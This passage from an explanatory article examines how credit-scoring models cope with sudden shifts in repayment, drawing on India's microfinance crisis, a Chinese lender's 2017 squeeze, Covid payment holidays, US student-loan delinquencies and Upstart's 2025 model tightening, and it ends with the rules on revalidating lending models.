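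A lender also had to know where the change applied, because repayment in other states held up. Suppose 30% of a lender's loans are in the affected state, where repayment falls to 10%, and repayment elsewhere stays at 95%. Average repayment is then 69.5%, below the 74% that the simulated microfinance lender needs to break even. If that lender's model has no feature for the state and relies only on the newest outcomes, the lender stops lending everywhere.

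The effects also reached other states. *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (Breza and Kinnan, 2018) describes a nationwide shock to lenders' access to cash, especially for lenders with loans in Andhra Pradesh. Borrowers whose usual lender was short of cash may have applied to other lenders, so the change in repayment in Andhra Pradesh could have changed the mix of applicants in other states.

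### A credit squeeze at a Chinese online lender

On November 17, 2017, China's central bank published draft rules that cut off much of the funding for online lenders and capped annual interest at 36%. Riskier borrowers could no longer roll over their debts, and many small-business owners defaulted. At one large online lender, the default rate rose three percentage points by the end of December and returned to its earlier level within a year.

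*How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used this lender's records to compare how well three models coped. It followed 343,976 personal loans, granted between May and September 2017, until October 2018. The first model was the lender's own machine-learning score, which used decision trees and 20 features that its staff had picked from about 300. The second was a logistic regression on the 13 of those features that a bank would normally have, such as card use and past card defaults. The third was a regression that added the other seven, which came mostly from borrowers' phones and online shopping.

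Over the whole period, the machine-learning score had an AUC of 0.639, compared with 0.607 for the regression on all 20 features and 0.594 for the regression on bank features. Before the shock, the score and the 20-feature regression performed about equally well. All three models became less accurate afterwards, but the score then did better than both regressions. The researchers suggest that it captured non-linear relationships that matter more under stress. In Hand's British loans, by contrast, the tree model's lead over the simpler model faded as customers changed.

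Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The lender had built its score beforehand but with more data, while the researchers fitted the regressions to the same loans they tested them on. Those loans' outcomes included defaults from after the shock, which no lender could have known about in November 2017. In a fairer check, the researchers fitted the regressions to 10,000 of the lender's customers from 2015 and 2016. The score then led even in normal times, and its lead widened significantly after the shock.

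The damage to the regressions looks modest when measured by the default probabilities that the models had given to people who defaulted. For the regression on bank features, the median was 24.0% among those who defaulted in October and November and 23.6% among those who defaulted in December and January. The median fell from 24.5% to 23.9% for the fuller regression and did not change significantly for the machine-learning score. The measured declines may be slightly too small, because the earlier group includes the last two weeks of November.

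Loan age could explain some of the decline in accuracy. All the loans began within five months of one another, so the whole set was older after the shock than before it. Most defaults come early in a loan, and once the most obviously risky borrowers have gone, the rest are harder to rank. Ageing also makes it harder to tell whether the shock was brief, because a default rate that falls as a fixed set of loans gets older does not prove that new borrowers would have been as safe as before.

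None of the models was retrained during the test, so the study measures how well fixed models withstand a shock, not how quickly a lender recovers. The lender responded by raising the score that applicants needed for a loan. It can reverse that change in a day if the squeeze proves temporary, whereas a model refitted on the winter's defaults would continue to score applicants as if those defaults were normal until the lender refitted it again.

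### Payment holidays that hid defaults

In Andhra Pradesh and China, lenders could at least see from their records that people had stopped paying. When the Covid pandemic began in 2020, governments and lenders in many countries let borrowers postpone payments, so a borrower who paid nothing could still have no missed payments on record.

A missed payment that goes unreported doesn't count as a default, so the credit-scoring model has the wrong outcome for that loan. The missed payment also stays off the borrower's credit file, so the model's features are wrong when that person next applies for a loan.

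In March 2020, the US government paused payments on federal student loans and marked delinquent loans as current, which changed the features used by credit-scoring models without borrowers having to make a payment. The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found in *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) that the median credit score of borrowers who had been delinquent in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 in a year. A later programme, Fresh Start, marked loans already in default as current, also without requiring a payment, and those borrowers' median score rose from 564 to 608.

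Payment holidays can hide a rise in defaults. Suppose a lender's default rate is normally 5%. In a crisis, 200 of its 1,000 borrowers take payment holidays, and 70 of them would otherwise have defaulted. Of the other 800, 30 default. The underlying rate has doubled to 10%, but the lender records 3%. Excluding borrowers on holidays from the data raises the figure only to 3.75%, because people who ask for a holiday are riskier than the rest.

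The table shows what different models would estimate after ten normal years and then one year of this. It assumes that outcomes are known immediately and that the lender applies the change to all applicants by adjusting the constant b₀.

| Approach | Estimated default rate | Estimate for an applicant previously rated 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the holiday year out | 5% | 8% |
| Pool all loans equally | 4.8% | 7.7% |
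| Forgetting factor of 0.9 per month | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| The same factor, without borrowers on holiday | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| True rate if payments resume in the same conditions | 10% | 15.5% |

The fast learner does worst because it accurately fits the newest records, which falsely show fewer borrowers defaulting. With the 6% cut-off used earlier, it approves the applicant in the last column, at an expected loss of about $95. The pooled model's estimate is also wrong, but the model still refuses the loan. Leaving the year out is safer than learning from it, although the resulting estimate still doesn't reflect the doubling in risk.

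With a 12-month outcome window, loans that spent the whole window under payment holidays enter the training data just as the holidays end. Their records look the best, so a model that adapts quickly to new data would lower its risk estimates when borrowers have to start paying again. Provisional labels cause a similar error, which a lender can correct using the usual timing of defaults, but a payment holiday changes that timing. Government support can also lower defaults while repayment records remain accurate, as the online lender Upstart found after stimulus payments ended.

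In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them (about 35%) reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, attribute this to large changes in economic conditions, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which required banks to recalibrate their models.

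The 35% figure is weak evidence about credit scoring. It covers models for every purpose, including customer service and financial crime, and the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) cautions that the survey did not measure the size of the effects. The August 2020 survey was also too early to judge default predictions, because no loan granted since the start of the pandemic had been observed for 12 months.

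The Bank recommended more continuous monitoring, which helps only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. A bank that recalibrated its model to the defaults recorded during the payment holidays would have moved its estimates in the wrong direction. The survey did not cover whether banks overrode their models or excluded the period from training.

The British government guaranteed 100% of every Bounce Back Loan to businesses, and applicants faced no assessment of their creditworthiness. Like the loans that Monedo granted at random, these loans may show how applicants repay when no scorecard has filtered them. But the absence of checks may also have attracted people who would never have applied for an ordinary loan.

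### The return of student-loan delinquencies

American student borrowers had to resume payments in October 2023, but for another year the government kept missed payments off credit files. The New York Fed estimated that by the end of those 12 months, 9.7 million borrowers were behind on more than $250 billion of debt. This was 15.6% of student-loan balances, slightly above the pre-pandemic peak of 14.8%, but credit files showed a delinquency rate below 1%. The New York Fed made its estimate by combining credit files with the government's loan records. A lender that keeps its own log of who has paused payments could correct its data in a similar way.

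Student loan delinquencies reappeared on credit files in the first quarter of 2025, and the recorded rate jumped to nearly 8% of balances. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) compares borrowers' scores before and after.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
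| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points from their credit scores after missing student-loan payments in 2025. These drops are close to what the New York Fed had predicted from delinquencies between 2016 and 2019, when borrowers with scores below 620 lost 87 points on average and those at 760 or above lost 171. The match shows that the scoring formula had not changed, but not whether a missed student-loan payment was as strong a sign of trouble in 2025 as in 2019.

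The meaning of student-loan delinquency changed abruptly twice for lenders that used it as a feature. Suppose 10% of a car-loan company's applicants are behind on student loans and default on their car loans 25% of the time, while the rest default 5% of the time. Before the pause, the company can tell the two groups apart and lends only to the second. During the pause, every applicant's file looks clean, so applicants with clean files default 7% of the time, a rate at which the company loses money. A model with the old weights still predicts 5% and approves everyone, while a model that has relearned its weights predicts 7% and rejects everyone.

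When the delinquencies return, the old model is accurate again. The relearned model's data has included almost no delinquent files for years, so there is no basis for giving the feature any weight. The model still predicts 7% for everyone, and a lender using it rejects the 90% of applicants who would be profitable.

The old weights may not have become right again, because different people were now defaulting. A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments, so new defaults did not reach credit files until late 2025. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) counts 3.6 million new defaults in two quarters. These borrowers were 38.9 years old on average, compared with 36.4 for those who defaulted just before the pandemic. Roughly three-quarters of the new defaulters had not been behind on student loans in 2019.

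Their other debts suggest that default is still a serious warning sign. In early 2026, 56% of those with credit cards were behind on at least one, as were nearly 40% of those with car loans and 20% of those with mortgages. However, it is unclear which problem caused the other, because their average score had fallen by 91 points, to 476, which would have made other debts harder to refinance. Borrowers who missed only three or four months of payments may also be much safer than those who missed nine.

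These changes would not have triggered most lenders' general alarms. Delinquent and newly defaulted student borrowers make up about 2% of Americans with credit files. If 2% of a lender's applicants move from one of four equal score bands to the riskiest, the population stability index is only 0.003. About 5% of all household debt was in some kind of trouble in the third quarter of 2026, which Derby (2026) describes in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* as consistent with conditions before the pandemic.

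The rate at which student debt becomes seriously delinquent rose from 0.70% at the end of 2024 to 16.19% a year later, then fell to 7.72% by the third quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed. But the share of balances at least 90 days late kept rising, from 9.4% in September 2025 to 10.9% a year later, as Farrington (2026) reports in *New York Fed*. Fewer people were falling behind, but many who already had were not catching up. By December, 9.8 million people were in default and owed $250.4 billion, according to Farrington's *Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year* (2026).

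Credit files do not show all of these defaults, because bureaus delete them after seven years. In early 2025, only about 1.7 million of the 5.3 million borrowers then in default still had the default on file. More defaults may follow. About 7 million borrowers in the abolished SAVE repayment plan had their payments suspended during a court case, and very few had resumed paying by May 2026. Because default comes after nine months of missed payments, some of these borrowers might not default until 2027, seven years after the 2020 payment pause began.

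### Leaving a period out of the training data

A lender that excludes an abnormal period also has to exclude earlier loans whose outcome windows overlap it. With a 12-month window, a year of payment holidays affects loans granted up to a year before it began, so the lender loses about 24 months of loan data. For American student loans, the pause and the year of unreported payments together lasted 55 months, so a student lender using a 24-month window would have to discard more than six and a half years of loans.

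An online learner also needs a rule for weighting old loans across the gap. Suppose it uses a monthly forgetting factor of 0.95 and skips 24 months. If old loans keep losing weight during the gap, their total weight falls by about 70%, and the first new month counts for 15% of the estimate instead of the usual 5%. That is sensible if the lender expects conditions to be different after the gap. If the lender expects the old conditions to return, it should also stop the forgetting during the gap.

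Excluding a crisis from the training data removes the only evidence of how borrowers behave in one. Modelers can instead keep the loans and give each abnormal month its own constant, which absorbs a general rise in defaults without changing the weights on the features. Gambacorta and colleagues included such constants in their models. To make predictions for next month, however, a lender has to choose that month's constant in advance. When the researchers assumed it would equal the current month's, their results hardly changed. But they were measuring how well the models ranked borrowers, which a constant shared by all borrowers does not affect. The constant does affect each borrower's predicted probability of default, so a lender comparing those probabilities with a cut-off would need an accurate one.

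That choice depends on how long the lender expects the shock to last. With the $60 gain and $940 loss used earlier, the lender makes an average of $10 per loan at a 5% default rate and loses an average of $40 at 10%. It should stop lending if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the higher rate will persist over the life of the next loan. An official end date can help the lender estimate that chance, but the date may change. The US government extended its student-loan pause many times, and it lasted 43 months.

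## Upstart's monthly recalibration and its tightening in 2025

A lender that can't tell how long a shock will last can re-estimate its effect every month instead of relying on one forecast. Upstart, an American online platform that arranges loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, does this by tracking missed payments, converting them into expected defaults, and adjusting approvals and interest rates for new loans. Recalibration can stop a lender from making more mispriced loans, but existing loans keep their old terms.

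### Missed payments as an early signal

Upstart's models predict which stage of delinquency each loan will be in each month and how likely it is to move from one stage to the next. Defaults follow a first missed payment by 3–5 months, according to Upstart (2026), so a lender that watches the earlier stages can see repayment problems before loans default.

In an invented example, 1.5% of borrowers who are up to date miss a payment each month. Half of them miss the next one too, 70% of those miss a third, and 80% of those then default. The share of borrowers who start on the path to default each month is

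1.5% × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.42%.

If first missed payments rise to 1.8% and the later probabilities stay the same, the calculated default rate rises by a fifth, to 0.504%. The lender can calculate this in the first month, three months before the extra defaults occur.

The forecast will be wrong if the later probabilities also change. Suppose a payroll delay makes more people pay late, but only 40% of them miss a second payment. The share heading for default is then 0.403%, slightly lower than before the delay, so a lender that reacted to the first month's figure would have tightened unnecessarily. Payment holidays cause the opposite error, because they keep missed payments out of the records.

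Tracking early delinquency shortens the wait for outcomes only after a borrower starts missing payments. A borrower who will first miss a payment in month 20 still looks healthy in month 2. Upstart can still detect a recession quickly from missed payments on older loans, before the newest borrowers have had time to fall behind. Older loans don't reveal a change confined to new borrowers, such as one caused by a rival's new screening system.

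### Turning calendar time into an index

To separate the state of the economy from the quality of its borrowers, Upstart includes calendar time as a variable. The models themselves are proprietary, but the idea can be written as

log odds of a missed payment = f(borrower, loan, age of loan) + g(calendar month).

The term g resembles the monthly constants in Gambacorta and colleagues' regressions. It rises when borrowers with the same features and loans of the same age start missing more payments.

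The separation depends on f including whatever else has changed. Upstart's models use thousands of variables about borrowers and loans for this purpose. If new borrowers are riskier in a way those variables don't record, the difference can show up in the model as a worse economy. One check is to look at older loans separately, since a real downturn should raise missed payments on them too.

The company publishes the result as the Upstart Macro Index, a multiple of the long-run average default rate. A reading of 1.25 means that economic conditions are raising defaults to 25% above that average. Upstart calculates the index itself, using only personal loans made through its platform, so outsiders can't check a reading independently. The company also says it may revise past values when it changes its method, so a rise may look smaller in a later version of the series.

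A single index also hides differences between borrowers. In November 2025, Upstart's chief financial officer, Sanjay Datta, put the index at about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and "quite a bit higher" for those with credit scores in the low to mid-700s (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). A lender that raised every applicant's default probability by the same proportion would have been too strict with the first group and too lenient with the second.

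### How a rise becomes a loss

The level of the index matters less to a lender than how it changes after a loan is granted. If the index stays at 1.5, defaults are high, but the lender has already allowed for them in its interest rates and approvals. If the index was 1.25 when the lender set its terms and then rises to 1.5, defaults exceed the forecast by 1.5/1.25 − 1, or 20%.

The table applies this to a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loans, of which 80 would default under average conditions. Each default costs the lender $6,000.

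| Index when loans are granted | Index afterwards | Defaults expected | Defaults that follow | Losses above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 at once | 100 | 120 | $120,000 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 after half the expected defaults | 100 | 110 | $60,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 at once | 120 | 100 | −$120,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 at once | 64 | 112 | $288,000 |

If the lender had priced the pool to earn $200,000 after expected losses, it would earn $80,000 in the second row's scenario and lose $88,000 in the last row's. Faster detection would help with the next pool but not with these loans, because the rise came after the lender had made them. Upstart acknowledges that it can't accurately forecast economic conditions, so each reading shows its current assumptions rather than what borrowers will face over the life of a loan.

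### When the stimulus faded

The case in the last row of the table resembles the problem Upstart faced in 2021 and 2022. Government payments had helped American households keep up with their debts during the pandemic. When that support faded, people who had looked safe began to default more often, and loans approved using data from the period of support did worse than forecast.

The index values in that row are invented, but they show why fast adaptation can make this kind of error larger. A model fully adjusted to the good months would predict 64 defaults, and the actual 112 would be 75% more than predicted. A model that kept to the long-run average would predict 80, so the actual number would be only 40% more. A lender could limit the damage by never pricing loans as if the index were below 1, but it would then turn away some good business whenever an improvement lasts.

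Shareholders sued over the episode, but their allegations were about more than defaults. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse's summary of one complaint, investors alleged that the model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates, which affect the price at which loans sell. They claimed that this had reduced the share of applicants who took out loans and made Upstart likely to fund loans with its own money. The plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed that case in July 2022. A related case continued in Ohio, where the court partly granted a motion to dismiss in September 2023.

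These claims point to a second way the economy affects a lending platform. If investors who used to accept a return of 8% start to demand 12%, borrowers have to pay more even if their chances of default have not changed. The platform would then lose customers even with a model that estimated default perfectly. The claims don't establish how far defaults exceeded the model's predictions.

### The tightening of summer 2025

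Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its model, in early May 2025. The company's conversion rate, the share of legitimate rate inquiries that end in a loan, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 24% in the second, and Upstart attributed most of the increase to Model 22.

The index then rose by almost 0.2 during the third quarter before falling back. The model approved fewer people, set higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Conversion fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications rose by more than 30% to over two million. Fee revenue was $259 million, about 6% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a shortfall of roughly $16 million.

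Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans for the quarter, which at a conversion rate of 20.6% implies about 2.08 million inquiries. At the previous quarter's higher rate, the same inquiries would have produced about 69,000 more loans. At the quarter's average loan size of roughly $6,670, these would have added $460 million to the $2.9 billion that Upstart arranged, for a total of about $3.3 billion. That matches what analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

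Factors other than the index contributed to the fall in conversion. Upstart had begun including home-loan inquiries in the calculation that quarter, which it estimated would have lowered earlier conversion rates by less than half a percentage point. Its marketing had also reached people who were somewhat less likely to be approved. Borrowers were repaying early more often, which reduces the interest available to cover defaults, so the model raised the price of new loans. Still, Dave Girouard, then chief executive, called the model's caution "pretty much the dominant driver" of the fall.

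Datta told investors in November that the index was already falling but that approvals would take longer to recover, so fourth-quarter results would be hurt too. The company cut its forecast of fee revenue for 2025 from $990 million to $946 million. The third quarter can account for only about $16 million of that $44 million cut. Some of the rest may reflect a separate decision to charge slightly lower fees in order to make more loans.

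### How much of the rise was noise?

Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, attributed the model's behaviour to real volatility in the economy, the model's design, and sampling variance, the random error that comes from observing a limited number of borrowers. He said Upstart had changed its calibration method since the start of the quarter and expected the change to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion.

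Sampling error seems too small to explain the rise in the overall index. About 105,000 repayments fell due each day, or over three million a month. If 1.5% of them were first missed payments, Upstart would have counted about 47,000, with a typical random error of about 0.5%. On an index of 1.4, that is less than 0.01, whereas the index rose by almost 0.2. Borrowers in the same town or industry may fall behind together, which would make the error larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the rise.

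Noise matters much more in small groups. Gu described a model that responds to trouble among particular groups of borrowers, such as federal employees or service-sector workers. A group with only 50 new missed payments in a month has a typical error of 14%, or about 0.2 on an index of 1.4. These errors would largely cancel out in the overall index, but each would still change prices and approvals for the people in its group. Sampling variance is therefore a better explanation for erratic decisions about individual groups than for the movement in the published figure.

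Upstart has not described how it halved the unwanted swings, but the method affects how well the model can detect real changes. A lender that had relied on one month of payments would need four months to halve the random error by simple averaging, which would delay its response to a real change. Using data from similar groups can reduce noise with less delay, but it can also hide a change that affects only one group. Gu described the fix as reducing measurement error while leaving the model responsive to real changes, but Girouard, on the same call, expected the model to be "a little less responsive".

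The company's account did not convince analysts. American Banker reports that John Hecht of Jefferies found it confusing and at odds with the overall market. David Scharf of Citizens asked how much Upstart's model really differed from those of other lenders that use machine learning. On the earnings call, Reggie Smith of JPMorgan pointed out that competitors LendingClub and SoFi had reported strong lending that quarter. Girouard replied that Upstart didn't know how quickly its rivals' models responded, and that a lender can always find a way to grow.

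Finding out whether Upstart's refusals were mistakes would require trial loans or credit-bureau records. Strong lending by rivals isn't enough evidence, because they may have missed a real risk, and Upstart's good repayment figures cover only the people it approved.

Smith suggested that the model had produced a "false negative", meaning that it had wrongly rejected good borrowers, but Girouard disagreed. A few minutes later, Gu accepted that, with hindsight, one could call the episode "a bit of a false negative". In change detection, the term would be a false alarm.

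### Is overreacting the better mistake?

Girouard argued that overreacting is in some sense better than underreacting, because the model had corrected itself. But for applicants close to the cut-off, the two errors cost a lender about the same. The lender in the earlier example has a $60 gain, a $940 loss and a 6% cut-off. If the correct index is 1.4 and the model uses 1.6, it rates an applicant with a 5.5% chance of default at 6.3% and refuses a loan with an expected profit of $5. If the correct index is 1.6 and the model uses 1.4, it rates an applicant with a 6.5% chance of default at 5.7% and approves a loan with an expected loss of $5.

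The stronger argument for Girouard's view applies to loans that aren't near the cut-off. If the model underreacts, the lender charges every new borrower too little, and those rates stay in place for years. If it overreacts, the lender charges too much, but it earns a larger margin on the borrowers who accept and can make better offers as soon as the index falls. However, the safest borrowers can most easily find a cheaper loan elsewhere. Upstart raised rates a little for its highest-rated applicants that summer, without refusing them, and its lending to them fell slightly.

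Underreacting and overreacting also hurt different groups. Banks and investors fund most of the loans, so they bear most of the losses when the model underreacts, although Upstart held about $1.2 billion of loans at the end of September 2025. When the model overreacts, Upstart loses the fees on loans that aren't made. Its platform and referral fees came to $217 million that quarter, or about $507 per loan, so refusing an applicant can cost Upstart about $500 even if the lender would have made only $5. Rejected applicants lose access to credit, and people who accepted a more expensive loan in August don't automatically get a lower rate in October.

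Girouard told investors that Upstart doesn't overrule its model. Gu said on the same call that earlier in the quarter the company had been "knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative. Both statements can be true, because people can choose how strongly a model reacts to new data without changing individual decisions. That choice reflects which of the two errors a lender would rather make.

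### The lawsuit and the 2026 outlook

On April 7, 2026, a shareholder, Anthony Dunn, filed a proposed class action on behalf of people who bought Upstart's securities between May 14 and November 4, 2025. In the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), Dunn alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to negative economic signals, and that Upstart overstated the model's accuracy and issued unreliable revenue forecasts. The share price fell 9.7% the day after Upstart reported its third-quarter results.

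A bad quarter doesn't prove these allegations. Dunn would have to show more than a mistake by the model, since any model that adapts to new data will sometimes respond to noise. The suit concerns what executives told investors about that risk. The law firm Berger Montague (2026) listed the suit as pending in June 2026, the month when the deadline for investors to apply to lead the case passed.

Upstart's index stood at 1.53 on November 3, 2026, meaning the company estimated that the economy was raising defaults to 53% above their long-run average. The same day, the company lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). This time the company gave the economy as the reason, rather than an overreaction by its model. Gu, chief executive since May, said that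 economic conditions were putting pressure on the near-term outlook.

The cut falls entirely on the fourth quarter, so it is larger relative to expected revenue than it appears in the full-year forecast. Upstart had confirmed the $1.4 billion forecast only three months earlier, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations, Stock Jumps 11.3%* (2026), and third-quarter revenue then beat analysts' expectations. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves about $308 million for the fourth, compared with about $358 million under the old forecast and $370.5 million in the third quarter. The index had moved by only about 0.04 since October 5, so that month's change alone is unlikely to explain a cut of this size, although an index that stays high can hold back lending without rising further.

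### Rules on changing a model in use

American law does not prescribe how often a lender must update its credit-scoring model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a lender to use age as a predictive factor in a scoring system only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A system qualifies only if the lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability. The regulation does not impose this requirement on every model.

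The official commentary on the regulation sets no timetable but gives two examples of suitable checks: comparing delinquency rates across score bands, and testing whether the applicant population has remained stable. Only the first can detect a repayment shift that leaves the applicant mix unchanged. A bank that gets its scoring system from another company must also validate the system on its own loans once it has enough of them. A small bank may take years to accumulate that many.

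Regulation B also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and monthly recalibration makes it harder to give helpful ones. If a lender refuses an applicant in August whom it would have approved in June with the same file, it may tell them that their debts are too high, even though only its view of the economy has changed.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that called on banks to monitor their models continuously, compare predictions with outcomes, review each model at least once a year, and validate material changes. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate models annually. The 2011 guidance therefore sets out the principles, but not what supervisors now expect of every bank.

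Upstart's partners have been the lenders of record, so these expectations reached its models mainly through those partners. That would change under Upstart's plan to open a national bank, which would become the primary originator of its loans (Pape, 2026, *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*). The OCC would then supervise the lender that runs the model.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their providers must assess them against the Act's requirements before putting them on the market, and again after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and covered in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A monthly recalibration that follows a documented formula could be such a change, while replacing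 the model's architecture might require a new assessment.

The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs feed into its later training, which can happen when a lender trains a model only on the people it approved. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, but the delay takes effect only once the EU's legislators enact it.
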